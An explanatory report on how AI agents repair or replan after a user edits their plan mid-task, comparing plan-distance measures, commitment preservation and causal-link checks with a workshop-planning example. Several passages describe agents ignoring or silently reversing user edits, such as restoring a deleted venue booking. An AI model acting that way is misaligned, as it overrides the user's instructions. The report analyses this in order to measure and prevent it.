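# Repairing or replacing an AI agent's plan after the user edits it mid-task

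## Plans that users can edit while an agent works

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a booking system. Many agents first write a plan, which is a list or sometimes a graph of the steps they will take and their order. Some let the user see and change the plan, even after work has begun. A change made then leaves the agent partway through a plan that differs from the one it wrote. The agent can repair that plan or make a new one, and researchers in automated planning have compared these options since the early 1970s. Most of their work concerns plans that events have made unworkable, but a user's edit poses a further problem because it is also an instruction.

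### What a plan contains

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, uses very simple plans in which each step has three fields: the name of the agent that will carry it out, a title, and details in ordinary language (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). If the user asks for a spreadsheet of recent papers on a topic, the plan has two steps. A web-browsing agent finds the papers and notes their particulars, and a coding agent writes the file. The second step needs the output of the first, but none of the fields records this, so whoever reads the plan has to infer it from the order of the steps.

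Older planning systems recorded such needs. STRIPS, the planner for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, described every action by a precondition, which must be true before the action can run, and by a delete list and an add list, which together give the action's effects, or what it changes. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives the example of going through a door from one room to another. The precondition is that the robot is in the first room and that the door connects the two. The delete list removes the robot's old location from the system's model of the world, and the add list puts in the new one. When one step supplies a precondition of a later step, the later step depends on it, and a record of that supply is called a causal link. These dependencies turn a list of steps into a graph. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan,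 or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) draws an arrow from one step to another when the second step's preconditions rely on the first step's effects.

Language-model agents mostly lack this record, so the older methods are hard to apply to them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that plan repair works on formal plans, while language models write theirs in prose, so someone would have to build a way to translate between the two in both directions.

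Suppose an agent is following an eight-step plan to organise a workshop for a company. The dependencies are 1→2, 2→4, 3→4, 4→5, 4→6, 6→7 and 7→8.

| Step | What it needs from earlier steps | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect dates | Nothing | The agent knows which dates suit people |
| 2. Choose a date | Possible dates (1) | The workshop has a date |
| 3. Shortlist venues | Nothing | The agent has a list of candidates |
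| 4. Book a venue | A date (2) and a shortlist (3) | The workshop has a venue on that date |
| 5. Book a caterer for that venue | A venue (4) | The workshop has catering |
| 6. Draft the invitation | A venue (4) | A draft exists |
| 7. Send the invitation | A draft (6) | Guests can reply |
| 8. Book hotel rooms from the replies | Replies (7) | Guests have rooms |

The agent has finished steps 1 to 3 when the user deletes step 4, because the company has a room of its own.

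Steps 1 to 3 have been executed, and the others are pending. *Plover* (2026), which describes a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, represents the plan at any time *t* as a pair, *P*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *U*ₜ), where *C*ₜ holds the completed steps and *U*ₜ holds the rest. *C*ₜ is fixed, and only *U*ₜ can be edited. In the workshop example, the deletion removes one step from *U*ₜ and leaves *C*ₜ unchanged. Steps 5 and 6 remain in the plan, although both rely on a venue that no step now provides.

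### Repair, replanning and where the question came from

Plan repair changes an existing plan until it works again, keeping the parts that are still valid. Replanning makes a new plan from the current situation without trying to keep the old one. A repair of the workshop plan might put "reserve the company's room for the chosen date" where step 4 was, give the caterer the office address, and leave everything else unchanged. An agent that replans would start from what it now has (a date, a shortlist it no longer needs, a room) and work forward to the goal. It might produce much the same list, or it might swap the caterer for the office canteen or ask about hotels in the invitation itself. The new plan could well be better than the repaired one, but the user would have to read all of it again.

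In Tewari's decision model, the effort of repair grows with the damaged part of the plan, while the effort of replanning grows with the size of the whole problem. The model's third option is to abandon the goal or pass the matter to a human. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, uses "replanning" more broadly, to include repair, and sorts the methods by what the new plan has to respect: nothing, similarity to the old plan, or commitments that the old plan created and other agents have relied on. Only the case with no constraints is replanning in the narrower sense above.

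The question arose with the first robots that carried out their own plans. STRIPS made the plan, and a second program, PLANEX, supervised its execution. Before each action, PLANEX used the robot's current information to find the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps could still reach the goal. This let it skip steps whose results already held and repeat steps that had failed. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a scenario in which the robot has to push three boxes together. The robot detects that two of the boxes are already touching, so PLANEX omits the push that would have joined them. Then a door that the plan relied on turns out to be closed, and no point in the old plan is still usable. PLANEX calls STRIPS to find a way back to any of those points. STRIPS returns a five-step detour through two other doors, after which only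 the last push of the original plan remains.

Fikes calls that last manoeuvre replanning, but most of today's literature would count it as repair, since its whole purpose was to get back to the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues see in it a commitment to an existing plan, the idea that dominated the field for decades. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) gave the idea its present name in *Plan stability*, where stability means how much of an earlier plan remains in the plan that replaces it. They compared repair with replanning from scratch and argued that stability is worth having for its own sake. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) notes that the word "stability" comes by analogy from control theory.

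### Editing a plan and taking over in Magentic-UI

In Magentic-UI, a lead agent called the Orchestrator reads the request, asks a question if the request is unclear, and then displays its plan in an editor. The user can reword, add, delete or reorder steps, have the whole plan rewritten, or type a comment and let the Orchestrator make the change. Even when the user edits the plan directly, the interface sends the edited version to the Orchestrator, which writes an updated plan for the user to review. This repeats until the user accepts the plan, and nothing runs before then.

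Once work starts, the Orchestrator checks at every round whether the current step is complete, which agent should act next, and whether the plan needs replacing. The user can pause at any time to send a message about the steps to come, or click into the agent's browser to take control immediately. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who has asked for a seat on a shuttle bus, interrupts the agent, and picks a different seat by hand. Actions taken in the browser don't update the plan, so the interface asks the user to tell the agent about any changes. The choice of seat is as much an instruction as an edited step would be, but the agent encounters it as part of the web page's state.

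In Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, users can edit the plan directly only before execution. During execution, they can pause the agent, give written feedback or control the browser, so a user who changes their mind mid-task has to change the plan through conversation. When the Orchestrator determines that the plan is no longer adequate, it returns to planning and asks the user to approve a new one. In the published pseudocode, the replanning function receives the task, the latest progress assessment, and the plan up to the current step, but not the pending steps. If the working code does the same, a user's earlier edit to a late step would survive only if the task description, the assessment or the stored conversation happened to include it.

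Mozannar and colleagues also watched twelve people use the system for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes into a file, and working out the savings on aquarium passes. Ten changed part of the plan while the agent was working, "with varying degrees of success". Three were disappointed that the system had not taken in their changes, and one of them complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to go back to a completed step, change it, and rerun the task from there. This was a small qualitative study with first-time users and models from spring 2025. It shows that agents can miss edits made during a run, but not how often they do.

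Magentic-UI's plans were also short. The median was two steps on three of the four benchmarks tested, and the longest plan had nine, so the workshop plan would have been among the longer ones. The format did not support branches or parallel steps, although the workshop plan's steps for collecting dates and shortlisting venues could run at the same time.

Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* presents a successor, built for small models, that instead plans one step at a time to make correcting course easier. The user can still watch the agent, take control, and approve critical actions, but the announcement does not describe an editor for a plan made in advance. An agent that plans this way has few pending steps to show, so a user who wants to rule out the venue booking may have to wait until the agent proposes it.

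### How a user's edit differs from a disruption

Research on plan repair usually starts with something going wrong. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* considers an agent facing an "unexpected contingency" that makes its plan invalid. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* describes preconditions that fail because of outside events or other agents' actions, and Tewari's examples are a cancelled flight and a software service that starts refusing requests. In all of these cases, the user's wishes do not change. The agent may use any repair that reaches the goal, and if the airline reinstated the flight, the agent could return to the original plan.

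Some earlier work on plan repair covers changed goals, although *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work as dealing with fixed goals and treats a change from the user as a separate source of trouble. Fox and colleagues name both changed goals and changed circumstances as reasons why a plan may need replacing. Talamadupula and colleagues include both in their definition, in which the agent has a plan for the problem ⟨*I*, *G*⟩, with initial state *I* and goals *G*, and must now solve ⟨*I*′, *G*′⟩.

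An edited step still does not fit this scheme neatly. The user who deletes step 4 has changed the plan but said nothing about *I* or *G*, so the agent has to work out which of them has changed. If it assumes that neither has, booking a venue remains the sensible next step, and a competent planner will restore it. The resulting plan could be carried out in full and would provide a venue, but it would still be a failure because the user had just ruled that booking out. If stability is measured by similarity to the agent's original plan, restoring the deleted step also gets a perfect score. A plan revised after an edit therefore has to pass a test that does not apply after a cancelled flight: the edit must still be in force when the agent acts. Edit preservation is the share of the user's edits that meet this test.

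To honour the edit, the agent needs some idea of what the user meant by it. Zhai and colleagues distinguish revisions that add a requirement, narrow one or replace one, and their experiments also include cancelling a requirement and changing the order of priorities. The deletion of step 4 could be a replacement (a different room) or a cancellation (no room, because the workshop has moved online). If it is a replacement, the caterer needs a new address. If it is a cancellation, the agent should drop the caterer and the hotel rooms. In Zhai and colleagues' model, a revision arrives as an explicit addition to the task specification, which gives the agent much more information than a line deleted from a list.

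If the agent learns about the company's room, the repair is easy. Tewari observes that when a broken step has a substitute with the same effect, the steps that depend on it can stay in the plan. Fikes and colleagues imagined a similar case in 1972, in which a robot on its way to push a box under a window finds another box already there, and PLANEX lets the plan proceed. The robot could discover the box for itself, but the workshop agent may only be able to learn about the room from the user.

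An edit also differs from a cancelled flight in that the user may be mistaken. They might delete the wrong line, delete the right one without noticing that the invitation needs an address, or believe that the room is free on a day when another team has it. An agent that obeys without checking will carry the error into every later step, while one that quietly corrects the plan will overrule the user. The agent can ask instead, but users don't always welcome this. In the Magentic-UI study, three participants found it excessive to request a change to the plan and then have to approve the resulting plan, while two welcomed interruptions for clarifying questions. That is very few people, but their responses suggest that the content of the question matters. Asking which room the company means would give the agent the address it needs for steps 5 and 6, whereas asking the user to confirm the deletion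 would catch little more than a misclick.

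## How plan stability is measured

After the user deletes the venue booking, the workshop agent could continue in several ways, some of which would disturb the rest of the plan more than others. Researchers measure this disturbance as a plan distance, a number computed from two plans. A smaller distance means more stability. The choice of formula matters because a planner that minimises the distance can change anything the formula leaves out without increasing the distance.

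### Counting added and removed actions

Fox and colleagues proposed the distance that later measures extend or argue against. As Talamadupula and colleagues restate it in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, it takes an old plan Π and a new plan Π′, counts the actions in the old plan but not the new, and adds the actions in the new plan but not the old:

*D*(Π, Π′) = |Π \ Π′| + |Π′ \ Π|

The distance between two plans increases by 1 for each step removed or added, and by 2 for each step replaced with another. If the workshop agent swaps the caterer for the office canteen, the new plan is at distance 2 from the old one. If it also rewrites the invitation to ask about hotels, the distance is 4.

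Fox and colleagues wanted this number to be low partly for reasons that can be measured, such as planning time and plan quality. They also considered the mental load on people watching the work and the strain on the system carrying it out, which are harder to quantify. Fox and colleagues also expected stable plans to make an agent more predictable to other agents, but Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023) point out in *Plan Commitment* that nobody had tested this argument in a group of agents.

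Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, argue that similar plans are easier to check, since someone has to compare the new plan with the old one and make sure it will work. They suggest that different readers need different counts. A guest who was relying on a hotel room only needs to know whether that step was removed, so the one-way count |Π \ Π′| is enough. A supervisor who wants the whole revision explained needs the full formula, which also counts added steps.

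### Order and dependencies

The formula ignores the order of actions in a plan. The distance between ⟨*a*₁, *a*₂⟩ and ⟨*a*₂, *a*₁⟩ is therefore 0, although the two plans may lead to different results. For example, if an agent moved sending the workshop invitation ahead of drafting it, the distance between the old and new plans would still be 0.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, fill the gap with the method behind "diff", a program that finds the lines two files have in common. They look for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of actions that occurs in both plans in the same order, with or without other actions in between. Actions of the old plan outside this series are missing (*m*), and actions of the new plan outside it are extra (*e*). Dividing by the combined length of the two plans gives a score from 0 to 1:

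*D*ₒ = (*m* + *e*) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

For the plans A B C D and Y A C Z, the common series is A C. Two actions are missing and two are extra, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5. The plans A B and B A also score 0.5, whereas Fox and colleagues' formula gives 0. Patrón and Birch also compare outcomes. They list every fact that could be true at the end, count the facts on which the two plans' expected final states disagree, and divide by the length of the list. Their "plan proximity" is 1 minus a weighted average of the two scores, with equal weights by default. Two plans with few steps in common can therefore be rated fairly close if they lead to the same final state.

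A moved step counts twice in the order distance, once as missing and once as extra. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) uses an edit distance in which reordering is a single operation, weighted the same as repairing, adding or removing an action.

Neither version distinguishes a harmless move from a damaging one. In the original workshop plan, booking the caterer (step 5) and drafting the invitation (step 6) both depend on the venue but not on each other, so swapping them does no harm. Swapping steps 6 and 7 would mean sending the invitation before it is drafted. Both swaps leave seven of the eight steps in their old order and score 2/16, or 0.125.

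Causal links can tell these swaps apart. If *CL*(Π) is the set of causal links in a plan, the distance proposed in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* is the number of links that appear in one plan but not the other:

*D*₍CL₎ = |*CL*(Π) \ *CL*(Π′)| + |*CL*(Π′) \ *CL*(Π)|

Swapping steps 5 and 6 leaves all seven links intact, so the distance is 0. Swapping steps 6 and 7 breaks the link between them, because the invitation would go out before the draft it needs is written, so the distance is 1.

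Graph edit distance counts changes to both steps and links. It is the smallest number of node and edge changes that turns one graph into another, so 0 means a perfect match. He, Kim and colleagues (2026) use it in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* to compare plans in AMBIPOM, their prototype for editing the plans of several cooperating agents. The comparison is straightforward because AMBIPOM stores each plan as a graph whose edges show which step uses which output. Magentic-UI's plans have no such edges, so someone would have to infer them first, and any mistakes would carry over into the distance.

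### Wording, assignments and untargeted steps

Two actions in a formal plan either match or they don't, but a language model's plan is prose, so the same step can come back in different words. If the agent rewrites "Book a caterer for that venue" as "Arrange catering at the venue", a literal count gives a distance of 2 for no real change. A literal count can also miss a real change. After the user's deletion, "Book a caterer for that venue" can stay in the plan word for word while "that venue" comes to mean the company's own room.

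He and colleagues account for rewording by scoring the semantic similarity of the step descriptions from 0 to 1. Such a score should stay high despite the first change, but it can't reflect the second if it compares only the two identical sentences.

Another approach is to compare the commitments in a plan rather than its wording. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, study travel itineraries that have lost a flight, a hotel or an attraction. They divide an itinerary into slots, each holding one commitment: a flight for a route, a hotel for a city, or a set of attractions for a day. Preservation is the share of the original slots that keep the same assignment in the revised itinerary. In the study's single-disruption cases, it averaged about 65% for full replanning and over 90% for repair. They also count logical edits. Replacing one attraction with another counts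 as one edit, whereas Fox and colleagues' formula would count two.

Slots suit travel because most trips have the same parts. Choosing slots for an arbitrary task requires judging which details matter. In the workshop plan, the date, venue and caterer are obvious slots, but it is unclear whether the wording of the invitation should be one.

He and colleagues use "plan stability" more narrowly than Fox and colleagues do. In their experiments, an instruction targets particular steps, and stability measures side effects as the share of the other steps that the revision leaves unchanged. If a user asks for a new caterer and the agent also rewrites the invitation, the rewritten invitation lowers the score but the change of caterer does not. A revision can score high and still be wrong. When a language model rewrote only the selected part of a plan, stability was perfect by construction, but the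 resulting graph was usually further from the correct one than when the model rewrote everything.

### Similarity or commitments

All of these measures give every step, link or slot the same weight. William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued in 2005 that a new plan should preserve the commitments that people or other agents have come to rely on, rather than similarity to the old plan. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, which both co-wrote, illustrates the point with a traveller flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas. A friend there arranges to meet the traveller at the airport, and then a cheaper fare turns up. The traveller could change every flight and still meet the friend, provided the new route passes through Las Vegas at the right time. A plan that kept nearly everything except the stopover would be more similar to the original but would break the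 appointment.

The traveller is committed to the meeting but not to the particular flights. Talamadupula and colleagues therefore represent a commitment as a condition that the new plan should bring about, such as both friends being at the airport. Non-refundable tickets and deadlines can be commitments too. The researchers treat each commitment as a soft goal, with a penalty if the plan breaks it, because some commitments matter more than others and the only workable plan may have to break one.

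Changing the workshop's date and changing its caterer each count as 2 under Fox and colleagues' formula, but only a new date could disrupt people's schedules. By the time the user deletes step 4, the agent has chosen a date but nobody has booked a caterer. If the agent has told the people it consulted about the date, some of them will have kept that day free.

Keeping a plan similar might still be a cheap way of keeping commitments, since whatever people rely on comes from the plan's steps. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati tested this in 2014 with a simulated warehouse, where forklifts and transports carry packages from shelves to packing agents. They generated 48 problems, four at each size from one package to twelve, and disrupted the plans by making packages fall or vehicles break down. An existing planner, SGPlan5, then looked for new plans under three different instructions:

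- find any plan that works, with speed as the only concern;
- keep as many of the old plan's actions as possible;
- keep as many of the old plan's commitments as possible, such as a package reaching a particular packing agent, with each broken commitment costing 1.

To make all three comparable, they expressed similarity and commitments as the same kind of soft goal. For each action in the old plan, they gave the planner a copy that also sets a marker when executed, and added a soft goal of having that marker set. They gave commitments equivalent markers.

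No measure was a good substitute for another. Planning from scratch, without constraints, was orders of magnitude faster than the other two methods. The similarity method kept the most old actions but generally broke the most commitments, even more than planning from scratch. Talamadupula and colleagues offer two explanations. The few actions that the planner changes may be the ones that created the commitments, and an action that is kept may no longer fulfil its commitment because the world has changed.

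The experiment covered one invented domain and one planner, and problems that ran past 90 minutes produced no data. The planner optimised for similarity and reused none of its earlier search, so its slow times are not evidence against repair methods that start from the old plan and change it piece by piece. The result on commitments is more robust for present purposes, because one clear case can show that two measures can diverge, and here they diverged across a set of problems.

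Babli and colleagues treat reuse of the old plan's resources as commitment, so their distance compares the objects in each action. An identical object gets full credit, a different object of the same type gets half, and using the same kind of action counts for a further point. The commitment distance is the average distance between each action in the new plan and its closest match in the old one. In their example, a truck breaks down before a five-step delivery. One new plan uses another truck with the same driver, while a second changes both. Every action in both plans names a different truck from the original, so both are at distance 10 by Fox and colleagues' formula, but the commitment distance is 0.270 for the first plan and 0.457 for the second.

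Babli and colleagues then ran 60 randomised trials in which one agent's plan failed while a second agent was relying on its results. The second agent suffered 44 failures when the first replanned, 43 when it repaired for stability, and 19 when it repaired for commitment. Repairing for stability barely helped the second agent, which weakens the claim that stable plans make agents easier to work alongside. Repairing for commitment gave the first agent longer plans on average in all three domains. The domains were designed so that agents would interfere with each other, and each method ran on a different planner, so part of the difference may come from the software. In the planetary rover domain, all three methods caused the same number of failures.

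### Choosing the reference plan

Every distance is measured from a reference plan. Yuan et al. use the itinerary that the traveller accepted. He et al. compute graph edit distance from a "gold" plan that already contains the correct revision, which is possible in a benchmark but not during a real task. After a user edits a plan, the realistic choices of reference are the agent's original plan and the edited version.

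The original plan is a poor baseline for measuring distance. Suppose the user adds three steps and deletes one, and nothing else needs to change. Measured from the original plan, an agent that follows the edits exactly has a distance of 4, and an agent that ignores them has a distance of 0. Measured from the edited plan, these scores are reversed. The edited plan is also the last version the user saw, so distance from it better indicates how much the user has to reread.

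It does not solve the whole problem, as the workshop plan shows. The following calculation is this report's own and does not come from the published studies. The company's room is free on the chosen date, and the agent lacks only the address. A correct repair adds one step, "ask for the room's address", and leaves the others unchanged. A bad revision puts "book a venue" back. The agent could also leave the edited plan alone.

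| Revised plan | Distance from the original | Distance from the edited plan | Workable? | Deletion still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the edited plan as it is | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Add "ask for the room's address" | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Put "book a venue" back | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |

If distance is measured from the original plan, undoing the user's edit gets a perfect score and the correct repair gets the worst. Measuring from the edited plan gives both the same score, because each adds one step and the formula doesn't account for what that step is. A plan that cannot run is closer to the edited plan than either of them.

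The other measures also score the two revisions equally. Measured from the edited plan, the order distance is 1/15 in both cases, and both revisions leave all seven untargeted steps unchanged. The graph edit distance is 5 for both, because each revision adds one node and four edges. One revision brings back "book a venue" with four links (from steps 2 and 3, and to steps 5 and 6). The repair also needs four links, because the address and the date must each reach the caterer and the invitation, and the date used to reach them through the venue booking.

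Comparing distances can even lead an agent to choose the wrong plan. If the user deleted step 4, the venue booking, because the workshop has moved online, the agent should drop the caterer and the hotel rooms and add a step to create a meeting link. That plan is at distance 3 from the edited version. Restoring the venue booking gives a plan at distance 1, so an agent that minimised distance would restore it even though an online workshop doesn't need a venue.

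All the candidate plans contain the executed steps, 1 to 3. These steps don't affect a count of differences, but they raise the proportion of steps preserved. The correct repair keeps seven of the original eight steps (87.5%) but only four of the original five pending steps (80%). Later in a task, the proportion of all steps preserved can stay high even if the agent rewrites every remaining step. Counting only pending steps avoids this problem.

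### Edit preservation as a separate requirement

Distance cannot reliably penalise a reversed edit, so edit preservation needs to be measured separately, as the share of the user's edits still in force in the plan the agent carries out. The correct workshop repair scores 1/1 and the restored booking scores 0/1, whichever reference plan is used to calculate distance.

The main difficulty is deciding when an edit counts as "in force". If the user deletes "book a venue" and the agent adds "reserve a function room at a hotel", a check that only compares step names would miss that the agent has restored what the user ruled out. For a deletion, the check therefore has to look for any step that has the same effect as the deleted one. Even this requires some knowledge of why the user deleted the step, because reserving the company's own room also gives the workshop a venue, and the user may not object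 to that. A move is in force if the step keeps its new order relative to the steps the user moved it past, and a rewrite is in force if the agent's action satisfies the new wording. Edits that the user later withdraws should not be scored.

The definition refers to the plan the agent carries out because an edit can remain in the displayed plan without changing what the agent does. Stability compares one plan with another, while compliance scores, such as "plan adherence" in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), compare a plan with the actions that followed it. An agent could score well on both and still fail the user if it restored the venue booking the user had removed and then made that booking.

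Edit preservation is no substitute for distance either. An agent that respected the deletion and rewrote every other pending step would score 100%, as would one that left the plan broken. The requirements therefore need an order of priority. Yuan and colleagues put feasibility first and minimise edits only among itineraries that satisfy every constraint, on the grounds that preserving accepted arrangements does not make up for an invalid trip. Their constraints come from a request that stays the same throughout. For a user's edit, the natural extension is to add the edit to the constraints. If *E* is the edited plan and *F* is the set of plans that can run and that keep every edit, the agent should choose

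*X*\* = the plan *X* in *F* with the smallest *D*(*E*, *X*)

In the workshop example, *F* excludes both the untouched plan and the restored booking, and the correct repair wins at distance 1.

A planner could instead treat each edit as a soft goal with a penalty for breaking it, as Talamadupula and colleagues treat commitments. If each broken edit and each changed step carried a penalty of 1, restoring the venue booking would add a penalty of 2, so the planner would restore it whenever that saved three or more other changes. A large enough penalty for broken edits would prevent this, and the soft goal would then work much like a constraint.

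With a strict constraint, *F* may be empty, for example because the user deleted the only step that could provide something the goal requires. Yuan and colleagues treat a justified finding that no valid itinerary exists as a proper outcome, distinct from a failed search, and they do not allow a method to relax the traveller's requirements silently. When *F* is empty, an agent should likewise tell the user which edit conflicts with which part of the goal and let the user decide what to give up.

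## How deleting, moving or rewriting a step breaks other steps

An agent can choose the closest workable plan only if it can tell which plans are workable. When every step has a stated precondition and effect, software can find out by inspecting the causal links. Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, set out the checks and built them into PRIAR, a program that adapts an existing plan to a changed problem. They call a causal link a validation and write it in four parts:

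⟨*E*, *s*, *C*, *d*⟩

In a link, the effect *E* of a source step *s* satisfies the condition *C* of a destination step *d*. In the workshop plan, a link runs from step 4 to step 5 because step 4 books the venue that the caterer booking needs. Kambhampati and Hendler also treat the starting situation as a first step, whose effects are the facts already true, and the goal as a last step, whose conditions are what the plan must achieve. "Guests have rooms" is therefore a condition of the last step, and step 8 satisfies it.

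PRIAR looks for three kinds of fault:

- A link is *missing* if a step or the goal has a condition that nothing supplies.
- A link is *failing* if its source no longer has the effect, or if a step that could run between source and destination would make the condition false.
- A link is *unnecessary* if no chain of links leads from it to the goal.

Missing and failing links stop a plan from working, while an unnecessary link means that some of the work serves no purpose.

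A plan has at most as many links as its number of steps times the largest number of conditions on any one step. Finding the faults and marking where the plan needs repair takes polynomial time in the plan's length, whereas planning from scratch can take exponential time. An agent with a formal plan could therefore run these checks after every edit. But the checks only establish that a plan is correct according to the planner's description of the world. If that description omits the fact that a caterer needs an address, the checks won't detect that the address is missing.

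### Deleting a step

Deleting step 4 leaves steps 5 and 6 each missing a link. Steps 7 and 8 keep their links because the plan still contains a draft to send and replies to wait for. But step 6 cannot produce a usable draft without a venue, so the deletion also affects step 7, which depends on step 6, and step 8, which depends on step 7.

Deleting the caterer booking (step 5), by contrast, doesn't stop any other step from running, because none of them needs the catering. The only problem is that the plan no longer fully meets its original goals. An agent that checks only the steps will accept the edit without comment, while one that also checks the goals may add the booking back.

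A deletion can also make earlier steps pointless. If the user deletes step 7 because a colleague will invite people in person, step 8 loses its replies and the draft from step 6 has no further use. PRIAR removes any step whose effects no longer serve a purpose, then checks the steps that supplied it in the same way. It keeps a step that has even one remaining use, which can produce odd plans. Kambhampati and Hendler give the example of a traveller who planned to buy a newspaper at the airport before a flight. If the flight is no longer needed, the repaired plan still includes the trip to the airport to buy the newspaper. They note that buying it elsewhere would be better, but PRIAR doesn't search for such alternatives.

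### Moving a step

A causal link requires its source step to come before its destination step. If the user moves the hotel booking (step 8) ahead of sending the invitation (step 7), the agent will try to book rooms before anyone has replied. Moving step 7 to the end of the plan causes the same problem, even though the user hasn't moved step 8, the step that fails.

Moving a step can also break a plan when every step still comes after the steps it depends on. The workshop plan's eight steps only add facts, so none of them can undo another's work. But suppose the plan had a ninth step at the end, "close the reply form", and the user moved it to just after the invitation goes out. Step 7 would still come before step 8, but guests would have no chance to reply in between. The link from step 7 to step 8 would fail because the moved step undoes the condition that step 7 supplies and step 8 needs.

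To catch this, PRIAR records for each step the links between other steps that it may run between. The conditions on those links have to stay true while the step runs. Between steps 7 and 8, "guests can reply" has to stay true, and closing the form contradicts it.

The test is stricter for plans with parallel branches. If nothing fixes a step's order relative to the two ends of a link, the step could run between them, so PRIAR has to consider it. A "close the reply form" step on its own branch would fail the test even if the interface showed it at the bottom of the list.

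### Rewriting a step

A rewritten step keeps its place and perhaps its number, so a plan graph that stores only arrows between steps can be identical before and after the edit. Suppose the user changes step 4 from "Book a venue" to "Ask three venues for quotes". The step now gives the agent prices instead of a venue, so its links to steps 5 and 6, which need a booked venue, fail.

Some changes to a step's output are harmless. Kambhampati and Hendler give the example of a step that needs a quantity to be greater than 7, in a plan where the quantity is 10. If it turns out to be 8, the condition still holds, and PRIAR attaches the link to the new fact. Similarly, "Book a venue with a garden" still supplies a venue. A checker therefore has to test whether the new effect satisfies the old condition, because flagging every changed effect would raise many false alarms.

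Rewriting a step can also change what that step needs. "Book a venue within the budget" requires knowing the budget, but no step in the plan finds it, so the edited step itself has an unmet requirement. "Book the conference suite at the hotel" is a harder case if the hotel bars outside caterers. The workshop has a venue, as step 5 requires, but the caterer booking will fail because of a condition that was never in the plan's description.

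### How far the damage can spread

To find every step that may lose something it needs, the agent can follow the links forward from the edited step. The downstream set is that step together with every step that depends on it, directly or through others. Tewari calls it the validation footprint, because these are the steps that the agent has to check again. If *a* ⇝ *v* means that a path of dependencies leads from step *a* to step *v*, then

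*I*(*a*) = {*a*} ∪ {*v* : *a* ⇝ *v*}

Let *r*(*a*) be the number of other steps that *a* leads to, so that the set contains 1 + *r*(*a*) steps. If an edit is equally likely to fall on any of the plan's *n* steps, the expected size of the set is the average of these numbers:

(1/*n*) · Σ (1 + *r*(*a*)) = 1 + *R*/*n*

Here *R* is the sum of all the *r*(*a*), which is the number of ordered pairs of steps joined by a dependency path. For the five steps pending when the user makes the edit:

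| Edited step | Other steps that depend on it | *r*(*a*) | Size of downstream set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Book a venue | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 5. Book a caterer | None | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Draft the invitation | 7, 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Send the invitation | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 8. Book hotel rooms | None | 0 | 1 |

*R* is 7, so the average is 1 + 7/5, or 2.4 steps. For the full eight-step plan, *R* is 23 and the average is about 3.9, so the same kind of edit tends to affect more steps when the user makes it before work begins.

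Tewari also derives the limits of the average. Dependencies cannot be circular, so each pair of steps adds at most 1 to *R*, and *R* cannot exceed *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The average therefore lies between 1, when no step depends on another, and (*n* + 1)/2, when the whole plan is a single chain. The upper limit for five steps is 3, so the workshop plan is closer to a chain than to a set of separate tasks. The shape matters more in longer plans. An edit to a chain of twelve steps affects 6.5 steps on average, compared with 2.5 if the same steps form three separate chains of four.

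The formula assumes that users edit steps at random, which may not be true. If they mostly revise big decisions such as the venue, they will tend to edit steps with large downstream sets. Adding the set sizes can also overcount the steps affected by several edits. For example, steps 4 and 6 have downstream sets of five and three steps, but editing both affects only five because the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

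When an edit leaves steps without something they need, the downstream set is an upper bound on the damage. Deleting step 4 puts all five pending steps in question, but adding one step that asks for the address of the company's room restores the other four. Tewari treats the full set as an exact measure of the damage only when no substitute with the same effect exists. This matters when the agent uses the set's size to decide whether to repair the plan or replan.

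The bound does not cover every effect of an edit. No step depends on "close the reply form", so its downstream set contains only itself, yet moving it breaks the hotel booking. An agent that checks only the downstream set would miss this, and would also miss wasted work upstream, such as the draft that nobody will send.

### When the steps are prose

Most language-model agents have to infer these conditions and effects from prose, and recent tests suggest they will get some wrong. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from 6,885 how-to procedures on wikiHow, and three of the tests resemble the effects of a user's edits.

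In one task, a step is missing and the model picks it from four options. The best score was 78.2%. In another, one step comes from a different procedure on a similar subject, and the model has to find it. The best score was 71.1%. In the third, the model gets all the steps in a shuffled order and has to restore the original order. The strongest model did this for 63.0% of procedures, but for only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps.

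The ordering test gives no credit to a model that swaps two independent steps, even if the result would work just as well. On a measure that gives partial credit, the strongest model's orders were 80.6% correct. Some of the test's answers may also be wrong, since a majority of human annotators accepted only 81.5% of the procedures they checked. An agent responding to an edit has an easier task in one respect, because it knows which step has changed. But it must also work out which other steps the change has broken, and none of the three tests measures that directly.

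*CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell if one step of a recipe must happen before or after another. It has 2,840 questions about 57 recipes, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". The best F1 score, which penalises both missed and false dependencies, was 0.73, against about 0.5 for guessing. Most models reported too many dependencies. When GPT-4o answered without explaining itself, it correctly identified 92% of the real dependencies but only 19% of the independent pairs. Lal and colleagues suspect that the models assumed later steps depended on earlier ones because of their order in the recipe.

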